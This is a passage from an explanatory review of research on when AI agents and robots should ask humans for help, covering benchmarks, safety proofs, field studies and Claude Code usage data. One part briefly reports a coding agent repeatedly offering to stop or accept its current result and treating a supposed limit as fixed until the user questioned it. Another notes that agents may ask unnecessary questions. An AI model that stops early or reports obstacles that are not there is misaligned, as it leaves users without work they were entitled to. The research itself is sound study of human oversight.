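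Ideally, the weakened novice would do as badly on the training tasks as the real novice does on the test tasks. Danesh and colleagues accept a looser match. The weakened novice may earn up to five times what the real novice earns on the test tasks, but no more than half of what the real novice earns on the training tasks. In practice, checking this takes some trial runs in the new environment to measure how well the novice performs alone. The researchers left out environments where they couldn't meet these conditions and mention that the rehearsal worked badly in many of them, so the published results probably overstate how well the rehearsal works.

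Using a half-trained agent to set the cut-off for asking for help also assumes that it shows doubt in much the same way as a fully trained agent in an unfamiliar environment. The half-trained agent may spread its probabilities widely because it has learned too little, whereas the fully trained agent may be confidently wrong. A cut-off that catches the half-trained agent's mistakes could therefore miss those of the fully trained agent.

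### Twenty-three methods in nineteen environments

Danesh and colleagues compared 23 methods for producing a coordination policy. Five apply a threshold to a score computed from the novice's outputs, such as the probability of its most likely action or the gap between its two most likely actions. Seven use Deep SVDD, a neural network that maps familiar inputs into a small region and treats anything far from its centre as unfamiliar. They differ in whether the network receives the raw observation, the novice's internal features, the novice's action probabilities or some combination. Four methods ignore the situation: always ask, never ask, ask with probability one half at each step, or ask at random at a rate chosen in the rehearsal. The other seven seem to be versions of a policy trained by reinforcement learning on the test tasks with the real expert, which leaves 16 methods that follow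 the rules of the setting.

None of the 16 methods had the best score in more than three of the 19 environments. If the methods were equally good and the top scorer in each environment were random, at least one method would usually come first in three or more. The results therefore give no reason to prefer any one method in general.

Random asking beat more elaborate methods in several environments, which surprised the researchers. With a tuned rate, it is a stronger baseline than it sounds because it includes never asking (rate 0) and always asking (rate 1) as special cases. Still, a confidence score that identified the right moments to ask should beat it clearly and often.

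Methods tuned in the rehearsal did best in 14 of the 19 environments. This is weak evidence for the rehearsal, though Danesh and colleagues cite it as support, because 13 of the 16 methods used the rehearsal and would have won in about 15 environments if all the methods were equally good. A different experiment gives better support. They took the best method in each environment and tuned its cut-off or rate under the real test conditions. Scores barely rose, except in two video games, so the rehearsal had usually produced a setting nearly as good as the best available.

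The policies trained on the test tasks did substantially better than the best ordinary method in 10 of the 19 environments. Simple thresholds, which compare one score with one number, often failed to pick out the moments when the expert was most useful even when they were perfectly tuned, so choosing a better cut-off would not be enough. Danesh and colleagues conclude that researchers should look for richer kinds of policy.

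That conclusion goes a little further than the evidence. The better policies had practised with the real expert on the real tasks, and a richer policy without that practice might not beat a threshold. A large neural network can fit the training tasks in many more ways than a single threshold can, including ways that fail on new tasks.

The test-trained policies also did better in 15 of the 19 environments with the raw observation than with only the novice's internal features or action probabilities. Danesh and colleagues infer that a novice trained only to act alone doesn't develop much usable information about its own uncertainty. If so, a confidence threshold relies on a poor signal, however well the designer tunes it.

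A test-trained policy gives an estimate of the best achievable score, though not a strict upper limit, because reinforcement learning may miss the best policy. According to duo-ai's *Skyline* page, a person's decisions would make a poor upper limit because people can't easily tell when an AI agent needs help. A scene that confuses the agent may look simple to them, and vice versa. Nobody could use a test-trained policy in the setting the benchmark represents, because the tasks and expert needed to train it are missing. Such training becomes possible if the expert stays available and the agent keeps learning after deployment.

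### When asking can guarantee safety

None of these methods comes with a guarantee for a new environment. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove conditions under which an agent that starts with no experience can stay safe by asking. Their helper, a purely theoretical "mentor", follows a fixed rule and always answers. The agent has no separate training period, so it learns from the mentor's answers while it acts.

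The agent acts for T steps. At each step it sees an input x and either chooses an action itself or asks a mentor and takes the mentor's action. Let μ be the probability of avoiding catastrophe (irreparable harm) at that step if none has happened before. The chance of getting through all T steps safely is the product of the μ values. The agent's regret is the mentor's product minus its own. The agent never observes μ, just as a driver can see whether a crash happened but not how likely it was.

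Plaut and colleagues want both the expected regret and the share of steps at which the agent asks for help to go to zero as the number of steps, T, grows. The agent must therefore become almost as safe as the mentor over the whole run while needing less and less supervision. Low regret gives little assurance of safety if the mentor is itself sure to cause a catastrophe eventually.

Their main assumption is that the mentor's advice carries over to similar inputs. Let m(x) be the mentor's action for input x. For any other input x′,

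|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖,

where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the inputs and L is a constant. If L is 0.1 and the inputs are 0.2 apart, using the advice for x′ in situation x changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most 0.02.

This assumption is not enough on its own. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the mentor's rule can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm whose share of requests goes to zero has a worst-case regret that approaches 1, meaning the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided. This holds even if the agent knows L and all the inputs in advance.

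The proof divides the range of inputs, from 0 to 1, into many sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and an answer in one section gives no information about the others. With a million steps, 10,000 sections, L = 1 and 1,000 requests, at least 9,000 sections get no request, so the agent has to guess there and is wrong on about 450,000 steps. Each wrong choice carries an average risk of catastrophe of only 1 in 40,000, but together they reduce the chance of avoiding catastrophe to about e^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000.

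### What the algorithm does

An agent can succeed when the mentor's rule comes from a known class of limited complexity. Plaut and colleagues measure complexity by how freely the rules in the class can assign actions to inputs. A finite Littlestone dimension is enough for any sequence of inputs, while a finite VC dimension is enough only if the inputs aren't too concentrated in a few places.

Their algorithm keeps a weight for each of a finite set of candidate rules that approximates the class.

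1. With a small probability, it asks whatever the input is, and lowers the weight of every rule that disagrees with the mentor.
2. Otherwise it draws one rule, with heavier ones more likely, and notes the action it proposes.
3. It then looks among its stored answers for the most similar input at which the mentor took that same action. If even this input is too far away, it asks and stores the answer.
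4. If the stored input is close enough, it takes the proposed action.

Reweighting the rules limits the number of mistakes. The distance check limits the harm from each mistake to L times the permitted distance. With two possible actions and inputs described by n numbers, expected regret shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of requests grows like T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), ignoring constants and logarithms. A similar result holds for more than two actions.

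At n = 1, an agent would ask for help about 100,000 times in a million steps, or 10 per cent of the time, with a regret of about 0.01. At n = 10, it would ask at 72 per cent of steps, with a regret of about 0.5. Bringing requests down to 10 per cent at that n would take 10^42 steps. These are rough worst-case figures, and an agent in an easier environment might need far less help. Still, the theorem's guarantee is useful in practice only when a few numbers can describe what matters about a situation.

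The distance check in step 3 is a fixed threshold on novelty, much like the Deep SVDD thresholds in the benchmark. But the algorithm stores the mentor's answers, so a place stops being unfamiliar once the agent has asked there, whereas the benchmark's coordination policies learn nothing from the expert during the test.

### High reward as well as safety

An agent that avoids catastrophe may still achieve very little. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to Markov decision processes in which some actions can't be undone and nobody resets the agent. In its "Heaven or Hell" problem, one of two untried actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent that can learn only by trying can't tell them apart, so no algorithm can guarantee a good result without help or some other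 assumption.

Regret here is the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's, when both start from the same state and each follows its own path. Some earlier theoretical work compared the two only in the states the agent reached. By that standard, an agent in Hell does as well as the mentor would, because every action there is equally bad.

Under similar assumptions about the mentor's rule and about advice carrying over between similar states, Plaut and colleagues prove that an algorithm can keep both the regret and the number of requests growing more slowly than T, so the average loss per step and the share of steps with a request both go to zero. This guarantee is weaker than the safety result in one respect, because the total loss may keep growing. The rate also worsens quickly as n rises.

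The proof reuses the safety algorithm without changes. An algorithm that stays nearly as safe as the mentor in every environment covered by the assumptions must act much as the mentor does, so it also earns close to the mentor's reward. Avoiding catastrophe in only one environment doesn't ensure high reward there, since a car can avoid crashing by staying parked.

Earlier results by Maillard and colleagues and by Kosoy (both 2019) also gave guarantees on reward with outside help, but only for a finite number of states. An agent with enough time can ask about every state in a finite set, but a robot that never sees exactly the same scene twice can't do this. Kosoy's agent can end up better than its mentor if the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one, while Plaut and colleagues guarantee only that their agent approaches the mentor's performance.

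## How learned policies perform with real people

The mentor in these proofs answers every request immediately and follows a fixed rule. Most help policies were trained with helpers much like that, and few were later used with people. One exception is the tunnel robot of Jiang and colleagues, which people supervised outdoors while doing a second job.

### Training on recorded missions

The 134 training episodes supplied more than 99,000 sequences of 100 time steps each. At each step, the network receives local obstacle maps and measurements such as speed, explored area and time since the last alert. It condenses these into one internal summary, which it uses to compute a Q-value for asking and another for continuing. It also uses the summary to predict, on a scale from 0 to 1, progress without help and how useful help would be.

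The targets for the predictions come from later in the recording. For progress alone, the software measures how fast the explored area grew while the robot drove itself, leaving out periods when it was following an operator's waypoint. For usefulness, it measures how much the area grew after an intervention. The two Q-values alone decide whether to send an alert. The predictions help indirectly, because learning to make them pushes relevant information into the shared summary. The network minimizes

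L = L_Q + 0.5 (L_help + L_alone) + L_CQL,

where L_Q is the error in the Q-values, L_help and L_alone are the errors in the predictions, and L_CQL comes from conservative Q-learning. In its usual form, this last term is, for one recorded step,

log(e^Q(ask) + e^Q(continue)) − Q(recorded action).

If the robot continued at a step where Q(ask) is 3 and Q(continue) is 2, the term is 1.31, and lowering Q(ask) to 1 would reduce it to 0.31. The robot probably continued at most recorded steps, in which case the term mostly pushes Q(ask) down.

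The reward itself does little to discourage requests. An alert that leads to an intervention and then to new ground earns

1 + 10 / (1 + e^(−Δ)),

where Δ is the newly explored area. Any progress at all earns more than 6 points, and with Δ in square metres, 5 m² already earns 10.9 of the possible 11. An intervention without progress loses 1 point, and a step of progress alone earns 1. Let q be the probability that an intervention leads to progress. Counting only the immediate reward, asking beats certain progress alone whenever 6q − (1 − q) > 1, which means q > 0.29. The robot can therefore earn more by asking where it needs no help, as long as somebody responds. The trained policy nevertheless sent fewer alerts than the alternatives, and the conservative term is a likely reason.

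### Two kinds of threshold in simulation

Jiang and colleagues first tested the policy on new simulated maps, with 50 runs simulating expert operators and 50 simulating novices. A separate model for each group predicted where a person would place a waypoint. Every simulated operator responded immediately.

The first alternative was the movement and area alarm described earlier, which used no confidence score. The second triggered an alert when the learned model predicted progress without help below 0.2 and usefulness above 0.2. The third, LinUCB, estimated the immediate reward of asking and of continuing, added a bonus for uncertainty to each, and picked the option with the higher total, without planning ahead.

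| What triggers an alert | Experts: area explored | Area per alert | Novices: area explored | Area per alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movement and area alarm | 199.0 m² | 8.3 m² | 189.7 m² | 4.7 m² |
| Threshold on the predictions | 218.6 m² | 14.6 m² | 205.4 m² | 10.8 m² |
| LinUCB | 224.3 m² | 16.8 m² | 205.8 m² | 13.2 m² |
| Q-learning without the predictions | 220.2 m² | 17.4 m² | 198.6 m² | 14.8 m² |
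| Full learned policy | 232.0 m² | 21.1 m² | 217.0 m² | 16.7 m² |

The threshold on the predictions is the fairer baseline, and it achieves nearly three-fifths of the full policy's gain over the alarm. The full policy explores about 6 per cent more than the threshold and, with the expert operators, needs fewer alerts (roughly 11 per run against 15, judging by the ratio of the averages).

This is close to the comparison missing from Min and colleagues' household experiment, because the threshold already accounts for where help works. Jiang and colleagues interpret the remaining gain as support for combining the predictions with planning over a sequence of decisions. The combination did perform best, but it is unclear how much the planning contributed. Q-learning without the predictions also plans ahead, yet it explored slightly less than LinUCB in both groups and less than the threshold with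 novices. A version of LinUCB trained with the same predictions would have been a better test.

The usefulness score counts all the ground explored after an intervention, including ground the robot would have covered alone, so it can overstate the benefit of help. To check whether help made a difference, the researchers replayed 40 randomly chosen states with and without an intervention. The robot explored an average of 7.7 m² more with help (95 per cent confidence interval 6.5 to 9.0).

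### Twenty operators and a walking robot

For the field study, Jiang and colleagues recruited 20 people, most of them novices, to supervise a four-legged Spot robot exploring outdoors. Each person completed three ten-minute sessions in random order: one without alerts, one with the movement and area alarm, and one with the learned policy. Participants watched the robot on a map and could place waypoints when it needed help. Throughout, they also had to accept or reject the robot's labels for objects it had detected, based on photographs.

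| Measure | No alerts | Movement and area alarm | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Alerts per session | none | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by help and progress | none | 47% | 63% |
| Time from alert to recovery | none | 14.0 s | 11.0 s |
| Workload score | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Trust score | 3.35 | 3.73 | 3.48 |
| Rated usefulness of alerts | none | 5.21 | 5.29 |

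The workload score comes from NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire on which lower scores are better. The learned policy's advantages in area and workload were statistically significant, while its advantages in the number of alerts and their success rate were barely significant (p = 0.042 and 0.048). Recovery time, trust and rated usefulness did not differ significantly.

Multiplying the number of alerts by their success rate gives about 8.0 successful alerts per session with the alarm and 6.7 with the learned policy. Unsuccessful alerts fell from about 9.0 to 4.0. Most of the reduction was therefore in unsuccessful alerts, which fits the lower workload.

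The robot explored 82 m² more despite fewer successful alerts, which is harder to explain. The remaining alerts may have come at better moments. People may also have placed more unprompted waypoints when fewer alerts interrupted them, but the study's measures don't include these.

In the field study, the learned policy beat an alarm based on movement and explored area. The researchers had tuned that alarm on validation episodes, not for this outdoor site or these operators. The study did not test the rule that applies a threshold to the learned predictions, so it is not known whether the policy's 6 per cent advantage over that rule in simulation would hold with real operators.

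Participants said they looked for a robot that had stopped, slowed down or returned to ground it had already explored. Much the same signs trigger the alarm, and Jiang and colleagues suggest that this is why the alarm scored slightly higher on trust. If that is right, a help policy can improve performance without seeming more trustworthy, because people can't see why it asks for help.

### When the operator may step in unasked

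A supervisor who has just watched a robot fail may take over before it asks for help. Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024), in *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, designed a help policy to account for this. People watched a simulated robot arm collect objects from grocery shelves. For each object, the robot either asked the person to steer the arm with a joystick or tried alone, in which case the person could interrupt and take over. Together, the person and robot scored 3 points if the robot succeeded, 1 if it asked for help, 0 if the person interrupted and −4 if the robot failed. Working alone, the robot succeeded with 97 per cent of easy objects and 75 per cent of hard ones, which had obstacles in the way.

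In the model, the person's trust is a hidden state, either high or low. The robot keeps a probability b that trust is high and updates it after each object. Mangalindan and colleagues used the behaviour of 33 people to estimate how trust changes. Each person worked through 71 objects while the robot asked for help at random moments. With a hard object, a person with high trust let the robot proceed 94 per cent of the time, and a person with low trust 43 per cent. The researchers then calculated the best policy from these estimates, with no further trial and error. Under this policy, the robot never asks about easy objects, and it asks about a hard one when b is about 0.73 or lower.

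The same cut-off follows from the immediate rewards alone. A hard object is worth 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.25 points if the person doesn't interrupt. Trying alone therefore beats the 1 point for asking when

1.25 [0.94b + 0.43(1 − b)] > 1,

which gives b > 0.73. Planning for future trust seems to add almost nothing to the decision, although the state of trust itself matters a great deal.

At the start b is 0.82, so the robot tries hard objects alone. One failure with a hard object lowers b to 0.57. Each later request for help with a hard object raises b slightly, and if nothing else goes wrong, the robot asks for help with the next four hard objects before trying one alone again.

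By Mangalindan and colleagues' estimates, the robot rebuilds trust faster by trying a hard object alone than by asking for help, although they describe these requests as a way to rebuild it. A request turns low trust into high with probability 0.13. Trying alone does so with probability 0.64 if the robot succeeds and 0.12 if it fails or is interrupted, which averages 0.29. Asking does earn a guaranteed point, and it doesn't put trust that is already high at risk. All of these estimates are rough, and the 0.13 has a standard error of 0.17.

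In a second experiment, new participants worked with this trust-aware policy and with a version that never asked for help, in random order. Among the 18 whose data the researchers kept, the median score was 84 with the trust-aware policy and 69 with the other version (p = 0.0007). Trust, measured by questionnaire, was also higher after working with the trust-aware policy, at 50.7 against 44.9.

The version that never asked was narrowly the best policy that ignored trust. Its estimated value was 1.02 points for trying a hard object and 1 point for asking. A rule that always asked about hard objects would have scored about 76 over the 40 objects, roughly halfway between the two medians. So perhaps half of the advantage came from asking about hard objects at all and half from tracking trust.

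### Learning from users' own interventions

When people take over a task from an agent, they also show when they wanted to be involved. Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) used these moments as training labels in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*. Twenty people each did 20 tasks on real websites with an agent that proposed one action at a time. They could let the agent continue, pause it or take over. The 400 recordings contain 2,748 steps by the agent and 1,476 by people.

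Participants stepped in to correct mistakes, to operate awkward parts of a page, and to enforce preferences they hadn't stated. Someone buying toothpaste, for example, might mention the brand only after seeing the agent choose the wrong one. Guo and colleagues sorted the participants into four groups by how often and when they stepped in and whether they gave control back. One group almost never stepped in, and another stepped in late and finished the task themselves. A third often traded control with the agent, and the fourth made brief corrections early on.

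The researchers then used imitation learning, with users as the teachers, to train models to predict before each action whether the person would intervene. The test set had 251 steps, and users intervened at 37 of them. The best of these models, a version of Gemma with 27 billion parameters, flagged 16 steps, of which 8 were interventions, and missed the other 29 interventions. Its accuracy was 85.3 per cent, the same as that of a model that never asks, because it made as many false flags as correct ones.

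Guo and colleagues report a 61.4 to 63.4 per cent improvement in accuracy, by which they mean percentage points gained over untrained versions of the same models, which were right 23.9 and 18.3 per cent of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro, without special training, caught 16 of the 37 interventions but raised 59 false alarms. Training mainly taught the models to interrupt less. The trained model also does better on a separate timing score, but a model that never asks would score about 0.68 under the published formula, while the results list 0.

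The researchers then built the prediction model into a working browser agent, which prompted the user only when the model predicted an intervention. Sixteen people used it, 4 from the original group and 12 new ones, and their ratings averaged 36.8 per cent higher than the earlier ratings of the old agent. For instance, the rating for finishing faster than without an agent rose from 4.05 to 5.25 out of 7.

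The study did not compare the two agents side by side in randomized groups, and the figure measures people's opinions rather than how many tasks they completed. Guo and colleagues attribute the rise to the prediction model because the underlying agent was the same. But a model that catches about a fifth of interventions mostly leaves people alone, and they may have liked that more than the timing of the prompts. A comparison with an agent that never prompted would have tested this.

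The labels also reflect people's habits of intervening. They record when someone intervened, but not whether it helped or whether an earlier question would have prevented problems. Users who never intervened supplied no positive examples, so the researchers left them out of the training data, though some may have needed a question as much as those who did intervene.

### Language models with real users

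*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) gives a more direct comparison, in which people worked with either a model trained to ask or its base version. The trained model produced results closer to the reference and used an average of 2,698 tokens (pieces of text) per round, against 5,563 for the base version. After adjusting for the number of questions and the image involved, it still used 1,420 fewer tokens. It also asked fewer yes-or-no questions, and people's answers contained less hedging and guesswork. This is good evidence that training can improve questions for real users, but the study doesn't compare the trained model with a rule for when to ask.

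Far more people receive requests for help from commercial coding agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code, the company's coding product, stopped for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On the most complex tasks, it asked in 16.4 per cent of turns and people interrupted it in 7.1 per cent, according to a blog post by the software company Cosmic. Anthropic trains its models to ask about ambiguous tasks, but these figures describe the whole product, including its settings and planning features, rather than an isolated help policy.

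How often an agent asks for help depends heavily on what counts as asking. In a sample of 500,000 completed turns, the agent most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches, which accounted for 35 per cent of stops. Only 13 per cent were to clarify a vague request, 12 per cent to get missing credentials or access, and 11 per cent to get approval. Claude itself classified the reasons for stopping. Anthropic cautions that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, so a rising rate of questions shows only that the agent responds to difficulty in some way.

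Some of an agent's questions are closer to offers to stop working than to requests for help. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) examines one project in which a person used Claude Code to speed up low-level computing code. The agent asked 35 structured questions, and 24 of them included an option to accept the current result or stop. The large improvements came after the person questioned a supposed limit or directed the work to another part of the system, and none came after a message that supplied missing information. Even an agent that judges its own uncertainty well has no reason to ask for a better solution if it doesn't suspect one exists.

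### What simulated helpers leave out

People may be busy or decide that an alert doesn't matter, but three evaluations leave out these possibilities. HiL-Bench immediately answers a well-targeted question from a stored list, the experts in YRC-Bench are programs that always act when called, and Jiang and colleagues' simulated operators never kept the robot waiting.

The fork in the earlier tunnel example shows how much this can change. Asking there raises the chance of success from 0.55 to 0.76, at a price of 0.1. Suppose the operator responds with probability v, the robot has one chance to ask, and an ignored request still costs 0.1. Asking is then worth

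−0.1 + 0.76v + 0.55(1 − v) = 0.45 + 0.21v.

This exceeds 0.55, the value of acting alone, only if v is above 0.48. A policy trained with a helper who always responds would keep asking an operator who responds 40 per cent of the time, and each request would lower its expected reward. Delay lowers that reward further if the robot stands still while it waits.

In the field study, 37 per cent of the learned policy's alerts either drew no intervention or led to no progress. This figure combines ignored alerts with unhelpful waypoints. If its alerts are ignored, a robot should ask at other times or ask someone else. If the waypoints are poor, it needs a more skilled operator or a reason to refuse advice. Rosenthal and colleagues' model treats helpers' availability and accuracy separately, but it assumes that the robot already knows both.

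Real people also make different kinds of mistakes from simulated helpers. Singh and colleagues added random errors to their planner, which later moves could often undo, but a person who misunderstands why a robot has stopped may give the same bad advice every time. Jiang and colleagues came closer to simulating this consistency by giving each operator a typical waypoint distance, drawn from records of real novices or experts, that stayed the same throughout a run. The learned policy explored 15 m² less with simulated novices than with simulated experts.

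Simulated helpers also wait until the agent calls them, whereas real supervisors step in unasked, so the number of requests can understate how much work an agent causes. In the grocery task, a person with low trust took over more than half of the hard objects that the robot tried alone. If an experimenter counted only requests, a policy that made fewer requests but provoked more interruptions would look less demanding than it is.

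Users differ, and they change with practice. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that the agent took about 5 actions after a prompt from a novice at the task and about 12 after a prompt from an expert. When a session ran into trouble, novices abandoned it 19 per cent of the time, compared with 5 to 7 per cent for everyone else. The data come from product use and include no count of the agent's questions, and a model judged each user's expertise from the transcript. Still, they suggest that some users may give much less useful answers than others to the same question.

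Training a separate policy for each kind of user is one response, but it leaves less data for each policy. When Guo and colleagues did this, the specialized models generally predicted their own group best. The exception was the group that stepped in late and kept control. It had only 11 intervention steps, and a model trained on a more active group predicted it better. Users may also change groups over time, so a policy fitted to someone's first week may fit them poorly a few months later. In the earlier Claude Code data from Anthropic, new users let the agent run without approving each action in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users.
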